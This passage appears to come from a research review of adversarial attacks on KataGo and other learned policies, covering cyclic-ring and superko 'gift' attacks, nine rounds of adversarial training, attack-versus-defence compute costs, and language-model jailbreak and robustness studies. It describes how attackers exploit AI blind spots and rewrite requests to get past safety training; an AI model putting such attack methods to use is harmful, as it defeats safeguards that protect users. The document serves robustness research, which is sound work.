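The last row measures the networks' judgement more directly. Each network predicts the final owner of a point on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A fully confident prediction of the wrong owner is off by 2, so its squared error is 4. Predicting 0, which favours neither player, gives a squared error of 1. The convolutional network did worse than this in 20 of the 24 games, and ResTNet in 11. ResTNet's average squared error of 1.07 was also slightly worse than always predicting 0. ResTNet was wrong much less often and less confidently than the convolutional network, but it had not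 learned to judge rings reliably.

Every game began with a ring already on the board, so the attack rate also doesn't measure how often an adversary could lead ResTNet into making one. The published margins of error, about 3 percentage points, are what 720 independent games would give. But the games came from only 24 positions, and the rates varied widely between them, so the results for new positions are less certain than the margins suggest.

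Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet. The vision transformer also did well against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, but a retrained adversary beat it most of the time. ResTNet might resist a retrained adversary better, but a test against a fixed one can't show whether it does.

The two experiments are therefore compatible, because mixing in transformer blocks may help a network evaluate rings even though a pure transformer evaluates them poorly. In tests on nine-by-nine boards, Ju and colleagues found that a pure transformer also played worse overall. It won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.60% for a convolutional network and 60.80% for the best mixture.

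The experiment also provides evidence about self-play, although it was not designed to. Its convolutional network learned only from human games and still badly misjudged rings, so self-play is not necessary for the mistake. One relevant similarity between human games and self-play games is that large rings are rare in both.

### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 could provide a much larger test, since these networks are far stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues trained. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, has moved its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer. It reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights with the same amount of search, but does not mention cyclic groups. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions or against a newly trained adversary.

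If a transformer judged rings correctly, the reason would also be hard to identify, because KataGo's training games have included cyclic positions since December 2022. Researchers would have to train similar networks with and without those positions to tell whether the design or the training data was responsible. A failure would be easier to interpret, because it would show that a strong transformer can have the weakness even when its training data includes cyclic positions.

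### Ladders and other earlier blind spots

Before cyclic groups, strong Go programs misread another simple pattern, the ladder. One player keeps putting a group in atari while the other keeps extending it, and the stones zigzag across the board. The result often depends on a single stone far away. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, and ELF OpenGo never mastered them.

A few years before the attack, Wu, who writes as lightvector, had already noticed that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had trouble with cyclic groups. He compares two-headed dragons to ladders, another known source of errors. The adversary added an automatic way to steer games towards such positions.

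Ladders, unlike rings, are common. Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million from human games, keeping only one per game. They froze their trained networks, added a small output to each, and trained only that output to predict whether the group under attack would escape. It was right 80.01% of the time with ResTNet and 59.15% with the convolutional network. Half the ladders in the data ended in escape, but unsure answers counted as wrong, so an output that was always unsure would have scored zero. Because examples were plentiful, a lack of data cannot explain the difficulty with ladders. The need to follow a long sequence across the board is a better explanation, and the choice of network seems to matter here.

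KataGo's input marks stones that a ladder would capture, so its network has less need to work out the sequence. A similar marker for cyclic groups would be easy to compute, since a program can trace which stones connect, but the marker would only identify the loop. The network would still have to learn to judge whether the group is safe.

Other blind spots look more like gaps in training. KataGo's developers countered the Flying Dagger opening by training the program on positions constructed by hand. The vision transformer did not train on those positions and had the same weakness. It fell behind in that opening when it lost to Ryan Li, then won a rematch in which Li agreed not to play the opening. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a classic Go problem that all modern programs failed. Wu then trained KataGo on only that problem for a week, using 28 GPUs. In both cases the developers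 changed the training positions but not the network's design.

### Which explanations remain

Independently trained programs share the weakness, so it is not peculiar to KataGo. The vision transformer has it too, so convolutions are not necessary for it. They may still contribute, as ResTNet's better results suggest.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave a network stuck with a bad way of judging groups. They also allow that the cause may be deep learning in general. The network that learned from human games is some evidence for this, but it is only one small network. Even if networks can learn the mistake without self-play, self-play could still make it harder to correct.

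Of the suspected causes, only a scarcity of examples was present every time a network first acquired the weakness, and adding examples clearly helps. But scarcity does not explain why KataGo networks trained on many cyclic positions still lose to new versions of the attack. The best-supported explanation is that networks learn a shortcut that works in almost every game, and when they see exceptions, they learn to handle those particular cases without learning the general rule. It is not known whether the shortcut is the repeated counting that Wu describes.

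## Defences and how they were broken

The main defence tried against the cyclic attack is to train the network on the attack itself. This works well against attacks included in the training, but each time researchers have trained a new adversary that beats the improved network, usually by capturing a slightly different kind of ring.

### Three standards for a robust program

Tseng and colleagues judge defences by three standards, one of which is human robustness. A program is human robust if it does not make game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. More precisely, they imagine an observer who knows where the program will go wrong and can ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally win games that it would otherwise lose.

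The observer chooses the moments because a person choosing them would have to foresee the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out beginners who save a ring only because they rush to capture stones that are already dead, a habit they would lose as they improved. The definition also has to specify which opponents count, since any program would fail the standard against a far stronger player who resigned whenever a person took over. Tseng and colleagues count opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and gray-box access.

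Training-compute robustness measures the cost of an attack. For a program π and a level p, it is

R(π, p) = the least computation that can train an adversary to win at least 1 − p of its games against π

The adversary may not use more computation per move than π does. Experiments can only give an upper limit on R, because a failed attack does not rule out an untried one that needs less compute. One adversary took 1,865 GPU-days to train and wins 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. R is therefore at most 1,865 GPU-days at p = 0.09, or 5.6% of the roughly 33,500 GPU-days used to train that network. At p = 0.5, R cannot exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because an identical program would win half the games, and an attacker who could copy the weights would not need to do any training.

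Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly extra search improved each network's results against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. Every defended network needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat this copy.

The defended networks also fall short of the human standard. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur could almost always save the ring by first capturing the adversary's group inside it, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

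### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

The pass rule stopped only the passing attack, and deeper search made the cyclic attack less reliable without stopping it. KataGo's developers therefore changed the training data in mid-December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. David Wu chose the positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that looked false but were real. Go players online later found more cyclic positions that fooled KataGo, and the developers added those too.

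This worked against the original adversary. Just before the change, that adversary had won all 50 of its test games against KataGo's 60-block network with 200 visits. By May 2023, it won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a newer 60-block network playing without search. With 1,600 visits, the newer network won all 400 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but built them in the middle of one side instead of in a corner, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, which suggests that the two networks misjudge somewhat different rings.

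Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on two later networks. Both of their adversaries started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so the table shows only the additional training for each:

| KataGo network | Additional training, in GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
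| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

To attack the December 2023 network, the researchers spent several months training an adversary against a series of KataGo networks, switching to newer ones as the project released them. This adversary builds almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer rings that worked against it, so the adversary had to specialise.

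In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. With KataGo using 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 one. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. The May 2024 network rates slightly above the best human players with 64 visits, and this adversary's 56% win rate in the last row was against that network using about a thousand times as many.

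Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions of KataGo by hand, learned both of the later cyclic attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the specialised attack work against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo kept defending in time, until he found a final threat that also captured a valuable tail of stones attached to the ring. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that this helped because the move looked natural even without an attack on the ring. The other attack, which uses a larger ring, was much easier to copy, and Pelrine succeeded with it on his third attempt, against 4,096 visits. A strong amateur playing unaided could therefore still beat KataGo after it had trained on cyclic positions for a year.

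### The gift attack

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo is White and has a stone on the middle one of three points in a row. Black stones surround points 1 and 2 on their other sides, while point 3 touches White's outside stones. This is what happens if White adds a stone at point 1:

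| Step | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | White | Empty |
| White plays at point 1 | White | White | Empty |
| Black plays at point 3 and captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Black |
| White wants to play at point 2 and capture one stone | Empty | White | Empty |

The last position is the same as the first, so superko forbids White's recapture and White has to play elsewhere. Black can then play at point 2, which connects the stone at point 3 to the rest of the group and turns point 1 into an eye. If the group already has another eye, it is alive. White could have prevented this by playing at point 3 at the start. After the capture, White can also make a threat that Black has to answer. The extra stones then make the recapture a new position, so superko allows it.

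The attack relies on positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board. The basic ko rule would allow White's recapture, because Black has just captured two stones instead of one. Some versions of superko would allow it too, because they also compare whose turn it is, which was White's before the gift and would be Black's after the recapture. According to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally use the basic ko rule, while the Chinese rules on the online server OGS include positional superko.

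Go players call this sequence "sending two, returning one", and it had troubled programs before. *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* records that in September 2005 a program called Viking5 resigned a game it was winning because the superko rule barred its chosen move.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a full game between the adversary, playing Black, and KataGo with 512 visits:

1. KataGo takes an early lead and estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24.
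2. At move 206 it offers two stones for the first time. It does so repeatedly over the following moves, and at first this does no harm.
3. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board. Its group there now needs only one more eye to live.
4. KataGo offers two more stones at move 344. The adversary captures them and completes the second eye at move 347.
5. KataGo still appears to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366. The adversary wins by 10.5 points.

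White would gain nothing from the gift even if White could recapture. The inputs to KataGo's network also include the ko rule in force and the moves that superko forbids, so the network had the information needed to detect the problem.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He points out that the choice of superko rule almost never affects which move is best. Similar shapes also occur fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from the harmless cases. This resembles his explanation for cyclic groups, where a rule that is nearly always right also fails in a rare case.

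The gift attack relies on a danger only two or three moves away, whereas the danger in the cyclic attack is many moves ahead. KataGo's policy and value heads both miss it, but a deeper search can find it, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. Training on examples of the attack also worked quickly. The developers added positions from it in February 2024, and the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

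Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo without search, but failed several times when it used 256 and 512 visits. He could build the right shapes, but KataGo did not make the gift. The attacker has to make the gift look like the best move on the board without drawing so much search to that area that the search finds what follows, and this balance is hard for a person to judge.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

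KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find each new attack before they could train against it. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by alternating attack and defence themselves, in the hope that the attacks would eventually run out. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. The victim trains until its win rate against the latest adversary stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
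2. The victim is frozen, and the adversary trains against it until it wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its computing budget.

In trial runs, the victim learned the defence more slowly when it had much less data from games against the adversary, and its ordinary play often got worse when it had much more. This method needs no hand-picked positions, but the victim needs more games to learn the same thing because it must reach each ring from an empty board.

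Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary otherwise played badly. With only 4 visits, the victim remained vulnerable. The victims also kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. The defence made them slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim's rating was about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network's, though still far above any person's.

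All nine new adversaries won by capturing rings, and they differed mainly in the group they built inside the ring. The second adversary made this group very large, the seventh and eighth added ko fights to it, and the ninth built a small diamond of four stones. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

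The final victim beat the eight adversaries from earlier rounds. A ninth adversary, trained against this victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds of attack, took 26% as much computation as the victim's, which also includes the training of the adversaries the victim learned from.

A real attacker would probably not have access to the intermediate victims, so the researchers trained a fresh adversary against the final victim alone, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet specialised in rings. It won 81% of games against the victim playing with 512 visits. Its entire training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the victim's.

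This adversary also captures rings, but it gets the victim to hold them together with "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner can play on the other, so the connection is normally secure. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary surrounds such a ring for more than 100 moves and then threatens to split the joints. The victim defends them, but each defensive move takes away a liberty from the ring. The victim makes the last of these moves at move 222, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. The victim could instead have captured one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

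With 4,096 visits, however, the victim lost only 4% of games to the fresh adversary. A second adversary, whose training started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% of games when the victim used 512 visits and 5% when it used 4,096. This adversary passes for its first few moves, and when it plays Black it depends on a default KataGo setting that stops White from passing in reply and winning on komi. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different cyclic attack.

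The two fresh adversaries and the gift adversary do not need to search more than the victim to win. The fresh adversaries had used 600 visits against victims with 512, so the researchers reduced the adversaries' search to test whether the extra visits explained the wins. At 64 visits, all three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games against opponents with 512.

The nine rounds of training seem to have made the victim harder to attack when it searches deeply. The original adversary, after a similar amount of training, was already winning most of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary shows that the final victim still has weaknesses at that depth, and the fresh adversaries may just not have found them. Their stalled progress is weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before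 it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much computation as defence, but the gap varied widely from round to round:

| Round | Defence, in GPU-days | Attack that followed, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| All nine | 282 | 5,114 |

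The totals are a poor measure of which side has the advantage, because each attack had to find a new way to win while each defence only had to stop one known adversary. The ratio also depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. For example, they estimate that they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth attack by starting against the finished victim with very little search. An attacker also doesn't have to go through all nine rounds. The first fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days in total, and the second took only 211 beyond the original adversary's training.

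Training the adversaries also took much less computation than training the networks they beat. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 9% as much training as its victim, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computation than Wang and colleagues had estimated, because they account for the deeper searches in its later self-play. Their estimate lowers the original cyclic adversary's computation from 14% of its victim's to 10%.

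Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to correct every kind of ring an opponent could create, while an attacker needs only one that still works. Wu adds that an adversary that has found one winning weakness gains little by looking for others. Each attack therefore reveals only one or two of the many rings that KataGo misjudges, and chance largely determines which ones.

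Wang and colleagues saw some reason to think that training KataGo further could eventually make attacks require too much computation. When they resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network, its win rate rose much more slowly than it had against the 2022 network. The increase was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the computation. Extending the curve by eye, they guessed that a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, roughly eight times what the original attack had needed to reach 94%. KataGo had gained this resistance by devoting only a tiny share of its games to cyclic positions, so a larger share might increase the required computation much further.

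The later attacks make that forecast less convincing. The May 2024 network had trained on 4.7 times as much data since the cyclic positions were added as the May 2023 network had. Yet its adversary needed only 293 additional GPU-days to win 75% of games at 4,096 visits, and the adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped. The comparison is not exact, because the two networks have different designs, the researchers had improved their training settings, and the later adversary started with the skills of the earlier one, though a real attacker could also start from a published adversary. The evidence so far does not show a steady rise in the computation needed to beat KataGo.

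Requiring a lot of compute to train an attack would also protect a program less if people could copy the attack. Pelrine used the larger ring against KataGo without training a network. A defence that made new attacks take more compute to find would help, but it would also have to stop the published ones.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training on attacks could work with a large enough collection of them. Stopping a known attack takes little compute, so the main obstacle is the compute needed to find new ones. One possible solution is to generate attacks without training a complete adversary each time. For example, latent adversarial training disturbs a network's internal activations directly instead of searching for an input that would disturb them in the same way. Another possible solution is to make networks generalise better from each attack, so that training on a few kinds of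 ring also helps them handle the rest. Nobody has shown that either approach works in Go.

### More varied opponents and continual learning

Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness. Nobody has reported testing equilibrium-seeking methods, such as the one behind DeepNash, against these attacks in Go. Another option is population-based training, in which the victim trains against a varied group of opponents instead of only against copies of itself. Czempin and Gleave proposed it in 2022 as a way to make policies less exploitable. Wang and colleagues think such methods may produce more robust programs than self-play does, but would require more computation.

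The victims in the nine-round experiment trained against several adversaries, but each adversary had started from the previous one, and all of them captured rings. Adversaries trained independently might find a wider range of weaknesses. They could still converge on similar attacks, as the first fresh adversary did when it returned to capturing rings despite its early starting point. Training many of them would also take a lot of compute, since a single strong adversary can require more than a thousand GPU-days.

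Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep learning while people attack it. KataGo's regular releases offer a partial test of this. The specialised cyclic adversary from late 2023 beat every network of the same design that the researchers tried among those released from March 2023 until the developers added positions from its games to the training data. Ordinary updates had not removed the weakness, so a program that keeps learning would probably need to learn from the attack itself.

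A Go server might, in principle, be able to collect the games of an opponent that kept winning and retrain its program within a day or two. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's win rate against the cyclic adversary levelled off after about 14 GPU-days of training. However, the server would have to lose some games first, and the update would not protect people who had already downloaded the old network.

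In his Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks that fit this description, but those networks are no longer KataGo's strongest. The project began releasing larger networks in May 2024, and the researchers did not attack them because that would have required adapting their software.

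## What the Go results imply for other learned policies

The attacks on KataGo suggest that developers cannot count on very high average performance to make a learned policy robust. Go programs play far better than people, and the game has several features that should make a program hard to exploit, but KataGo was still vulnerable.

The Go results support the cautious conclusion that high average performance does not guarantee robustness, since one clear counterexample is enough to prove that. Concluding that other strong systems probably have similar weaknesses is bolder, because it assumes that Go is at least as favourable to the defender as other domains are. Wang and colleagues lean towards this bolder conclusion, writing that their success suggests "a broad swathe of other systems will be vulnerable", though they allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

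### Why Go should have been an easy case

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to expect Go programs to be robust, the first being their strength. In 2023, language models still fell short of people at many tasks, while KataGo was far ahead of every professional. If capability alone made systems robust, Go programs should have been among the first to become so.

However, a program can be much stronger than people without playing nearly perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on 22 endgame puzzles that an exact solver can fully solve. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point. A strong KataGo network found a correct move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. Much larger searches did not solve the rest, and in one position KataGo found a winning move with a short search but chose a losing one with a longer search.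 In matches against the solver from an easier set of winning positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time. No adversary had steered it into these positions. The errors are small, but they show that even a superhuman program can leave an attacker many mistakes to exploit.

The attacker's limited options in Go should also help the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which gives at most 362 choices per turn, whereas someone attacking a language model can type any text. But the choices multiply over a game. The cyclic adversary may take more than 100 moves to prepare a capture, and even two choices at each of 100 moves allow about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences. A conversation also has many turns, with far more choices in each, so it gives an attacker even more freedom.

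Go is also adversarial, so every training game includes an opponent that is trying to win, while an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs has faced no opponent. But KataGo's opponent in training was itself, with the same blind spots, so the games prepared it for attacks less than they might seem to. A system trained against many independent opponents might be better prepared, even in a less adversarial domain.

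Finally, Go doesn't inherently require a trade-off between strength and robustness, because perfect play is both the strongest and the least exploitable. An image classifier may have to give up some accuracy to become robust, because it can gain accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker can easily alter. A real Go network may still face a trade-off because its capacity and training time are limited. Tseng and colleagues' repeatedly retrained victim lost about 107 Elo points in ordinary play, a small loss for a program so far ahead of people.

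KataGo's defenders had two more advantages. KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and developers of other systems hope similar deliberation will catch mistakes. The defenders also knew exactly what to fix, because people can recognise a cyclic attack and teach a novice to stop it. Go was therefore a favourable case for defence overall, though self-play made it less favourable than the rules alone suggest.

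### How well the objections hold up

**A single mistake may matter more in Go than in most other settings.** KataGo falls too far behind to recover when its opponent captures a large ring of its stones. A film recommender that misjudges one viewer loses almost nothing, and a rare blind spot barely affects overall performance when errors are small and separate. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be a special case and propose testing the attack in other games and settings. This difference is a reason to expect less damage elsewhere, but not a reason to think that other systems lack blind spots. One error can also make an autonomous vehicle crash, and someone who finds a small error in an automated trading system can profit from it repeatedly.

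**The attacker can practise against a frozen copy.** No person has ever faced an opponent who could play a million games against an exact copy of them that forgot every game. People might have losing habits too, so the attacks do not show that human minds are free of such weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues' human standard, which is whether a person would make the particular mistake, partly avoids this problem, and an amateur would usually save the ring. Whatever the fair comparison with people, software does face such opponents, because anyone who can download a program, or buy one and run it, can practise against a copy for as long as they can pay for the computation.

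**Attacks can be expensive to find.** The strongest adversary of 2023 took more than 2,000 GPU-days to train, which most people cannot afford. But the passing attack took only about 20, and one adversary beat a defended network using less than 5% of its victim's training compute. If the same share applied to a system that cost $1 billion to train, an attack would cost up to $50 million, which a government could afford but a hobbyist could not. Nobody knows whether the share carries over. The expense limits who can discover an attack more than who can use it. Kellin Pelrine, for example, copied the cyclic attack by hand.

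**Developers can update a deployed system or monitor it.** This is the strongest objection. Wang and colleagues assume a victim with fixed weights, and Tseng and colleagues agree that defences that change during an attack or track past queries might make a system robust, though they did not test any. A company that runs its own service can limit queries, notice a user who keeps winning, and retrain. It cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded, and even a quick update comes too late if the first failure is a disaster. Monitoring KataGo's own confidence would also have been a poor way to detect the attack.

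The cautious version of the argument survives all four objections. The bolder one depends on evidence from other systems.

### Other games and simulated robots

The closest recent parallel is ByteRL, the card-game program that lost about 90% of its games to an attacker trained against a frozen copy of it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests generative models with an attacker that is also restricted to legal moves in a board game and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One version of the attacker chooses the move that gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chooses the move that most distorts the model's internal representation of the board, as measured by a separate predictor. A third player moves at random, which helps to distinguish the effect of a deliberate attack from that of unfamiliar positions. An illegal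 reply is a convenient test of failure because recognising it does not require a stronger player.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that controls ten players in a simulated 11-a-side football game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was the strongest program for that game. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions from which a weaker team would do better than TiZero:

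1. It divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell it stores one starting position for each of 51 comparison teams, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots.
2. It picks a stored position and shifts the players and the ball at random.
3. From the new position, the comparison team plays TiZero, and TiZero also plays itself.
4. It keeps the new position if TiZero's regret is higher than in the position already stored for that cell and team.

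Regret here measures how much better the comparison team does than TiZero from the same position:

V(comparison team, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team named scores, −1 if the other team scores, and 0 if neither does within 128 time steps. If the comparison team scores against TiZero but TiZero cannot score against itself, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1.

The average regret from random positions was slightly below zero, as expected when TiZero is the stronger team. A weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, and the weaker teams scored about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal.

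To exploit most of these positions, an opponent would have to create them during a match, and MADRID does not test whether one could. It also averages only four attempts per position, so some positions may look like weaknesses only by chance. One weakness needs no special position. TiZero's defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them, and in one example three of them let a slow-moving attacker walk past and score. Any opponent can choose to move slowly, so exploiting this weakness comes closer to an adversarial policy.

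Strong chess programs also make errors that a novice can recognise. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position without pawns and its rotation. With 400 search steps per position, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1, in 0.09% of 200,000 comparisons. Across the checks, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

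The researchers then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied positions to make Leela more inconsistent. With 1,600 search steps, its first run compared with random sampling as follows:

| Difference in evaluation | Random positions | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

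The guided search found fewer small disagreements but nine times as many of the largest ones. A random sample of positions can therefore give a poor idea of a program's worst errors. Comparisons with perfect play also reveal weaknesses. Husna and Müller cite earlier work in which some chess endgames with only five pieces were far too hard for Leela's strongest network, even with deep search.

Earlier evidence that learned policies are vulnerable came from simulated robots, which adversaries toppled in 2019. Tseng and colleagues point out that those robots performed below human level, so they might have failed because they were not very good. The Go attacks ruled out that explanation for KataGo, but they do not show that a highly capable robot would fail in the same way.

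Together, these studies give good evidence that strong policies contain serious hidden errors. Outside Go, there is less evidence that a weak opponent can reliably exploit those errors through legal play, and it comes mainly from ByteRL and the robots.

### Are larger language models harder to attack?

Studies of language models usually measure an attack's success rate, the percentage of attempts that make the model misclassify a text it had classified correctly or answer a request it should refuse. These studies have found conflicting effects of model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists studies in which larger models were harder to attack, others in which they were easier, and others with no clear trend. Most compared only two to five sizes from one family of models.

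Canale also measured how much computation it takes to defend larger models, using data from an experiment that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The compute needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew in proportion to

N<sup>0.60</sup>

where N is the size of the model. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much defensive training, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6 times. Training the larger model in the first place takes at least ten times as much compute if the amount of data stays the same, so the defence takes up a shrinking share of the total. This result covers text classifiers and one defence, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

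Howe and colleagues tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. One attack on models that judged film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size.

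Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn the defence, but more compute. Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Each time the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. This gave attackers the advantage at every size tested, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking very large models would eventually take more compute than defending them. Successive KataGo networks have not shown such a steady improvement.

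As in Go, the defences also generalised only partly to new versions of the attack. Larger classifiers were more robust than smaller ones when the attack changed slightly, but none was reliably robust to larger changes.

Success rates alone can hide how much effort an attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Success rates were similar at all sizes. With a compute-intensive attack, breaking the largest model took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest, but with an attack that needed little compute, it took only 2.8 times as much. Reporting only success rates would have missed the larger models' extra protection, and using only the compute-intensive attack would have exaggerated it.

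Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is a little like giving KataGo more visits. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that extra reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini significantly more robust to several kinds of attack, whereas larger-scale pre-training had done little for robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, in models that process both images and text, extra computation helped most when adversarial training had already made the model fairly robust, and did little or nothing for models that started with no robustness. KataGo's search likewise helps less when its network rates every continuation as winning.

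All these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so they are better evidence about trends than about how easy current models are to attack.

### Self-play between an attacking and a defending model

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to safety training. A single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender, the defender answers, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

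Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Refusing always scores zero, so a defender in equilibrium never scores below zero, whatever the attacker writes. If a score of zero or more means that an answer is safe, all of the defender's answers are safe. Like the guarantee for idealised self-play in Go, this one holds only at equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge real training may never reach. It also depends on the judge being right about what is safe.

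On one difficult benchmark, the method reduced the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter model from 74% to 37%. Training the same model only against a fixed collection of attacks lowered it to 51%. The gains were smaller against an automated method that plans its attack over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66% for the same model and from 88% to 80% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

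The automated methods adapt to the model's answers, but unlike victim-play, they do not train a new attacker against the finished model. In Go, training a new attacker broke defences that had looked successful. The attacker and defender here also share one network, so the training may miss attacks that the network would never generate.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that did not change. The attacker came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% when both sides kept learning. The Go adversaries specialised similarly, each relying on one or two kinds of position that its victim misjudged.

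### Testing the worst case

Most benchmarks measure average performance, and a high average can conceal unreliable behaviour even when nobody is attacking. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five tries in a row right with probability

0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.86

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, forecast the same events from differently worded questions. For 12.5% of the events, its forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points. Random variation between identical queries accounted for less than a fifth of such large differences.

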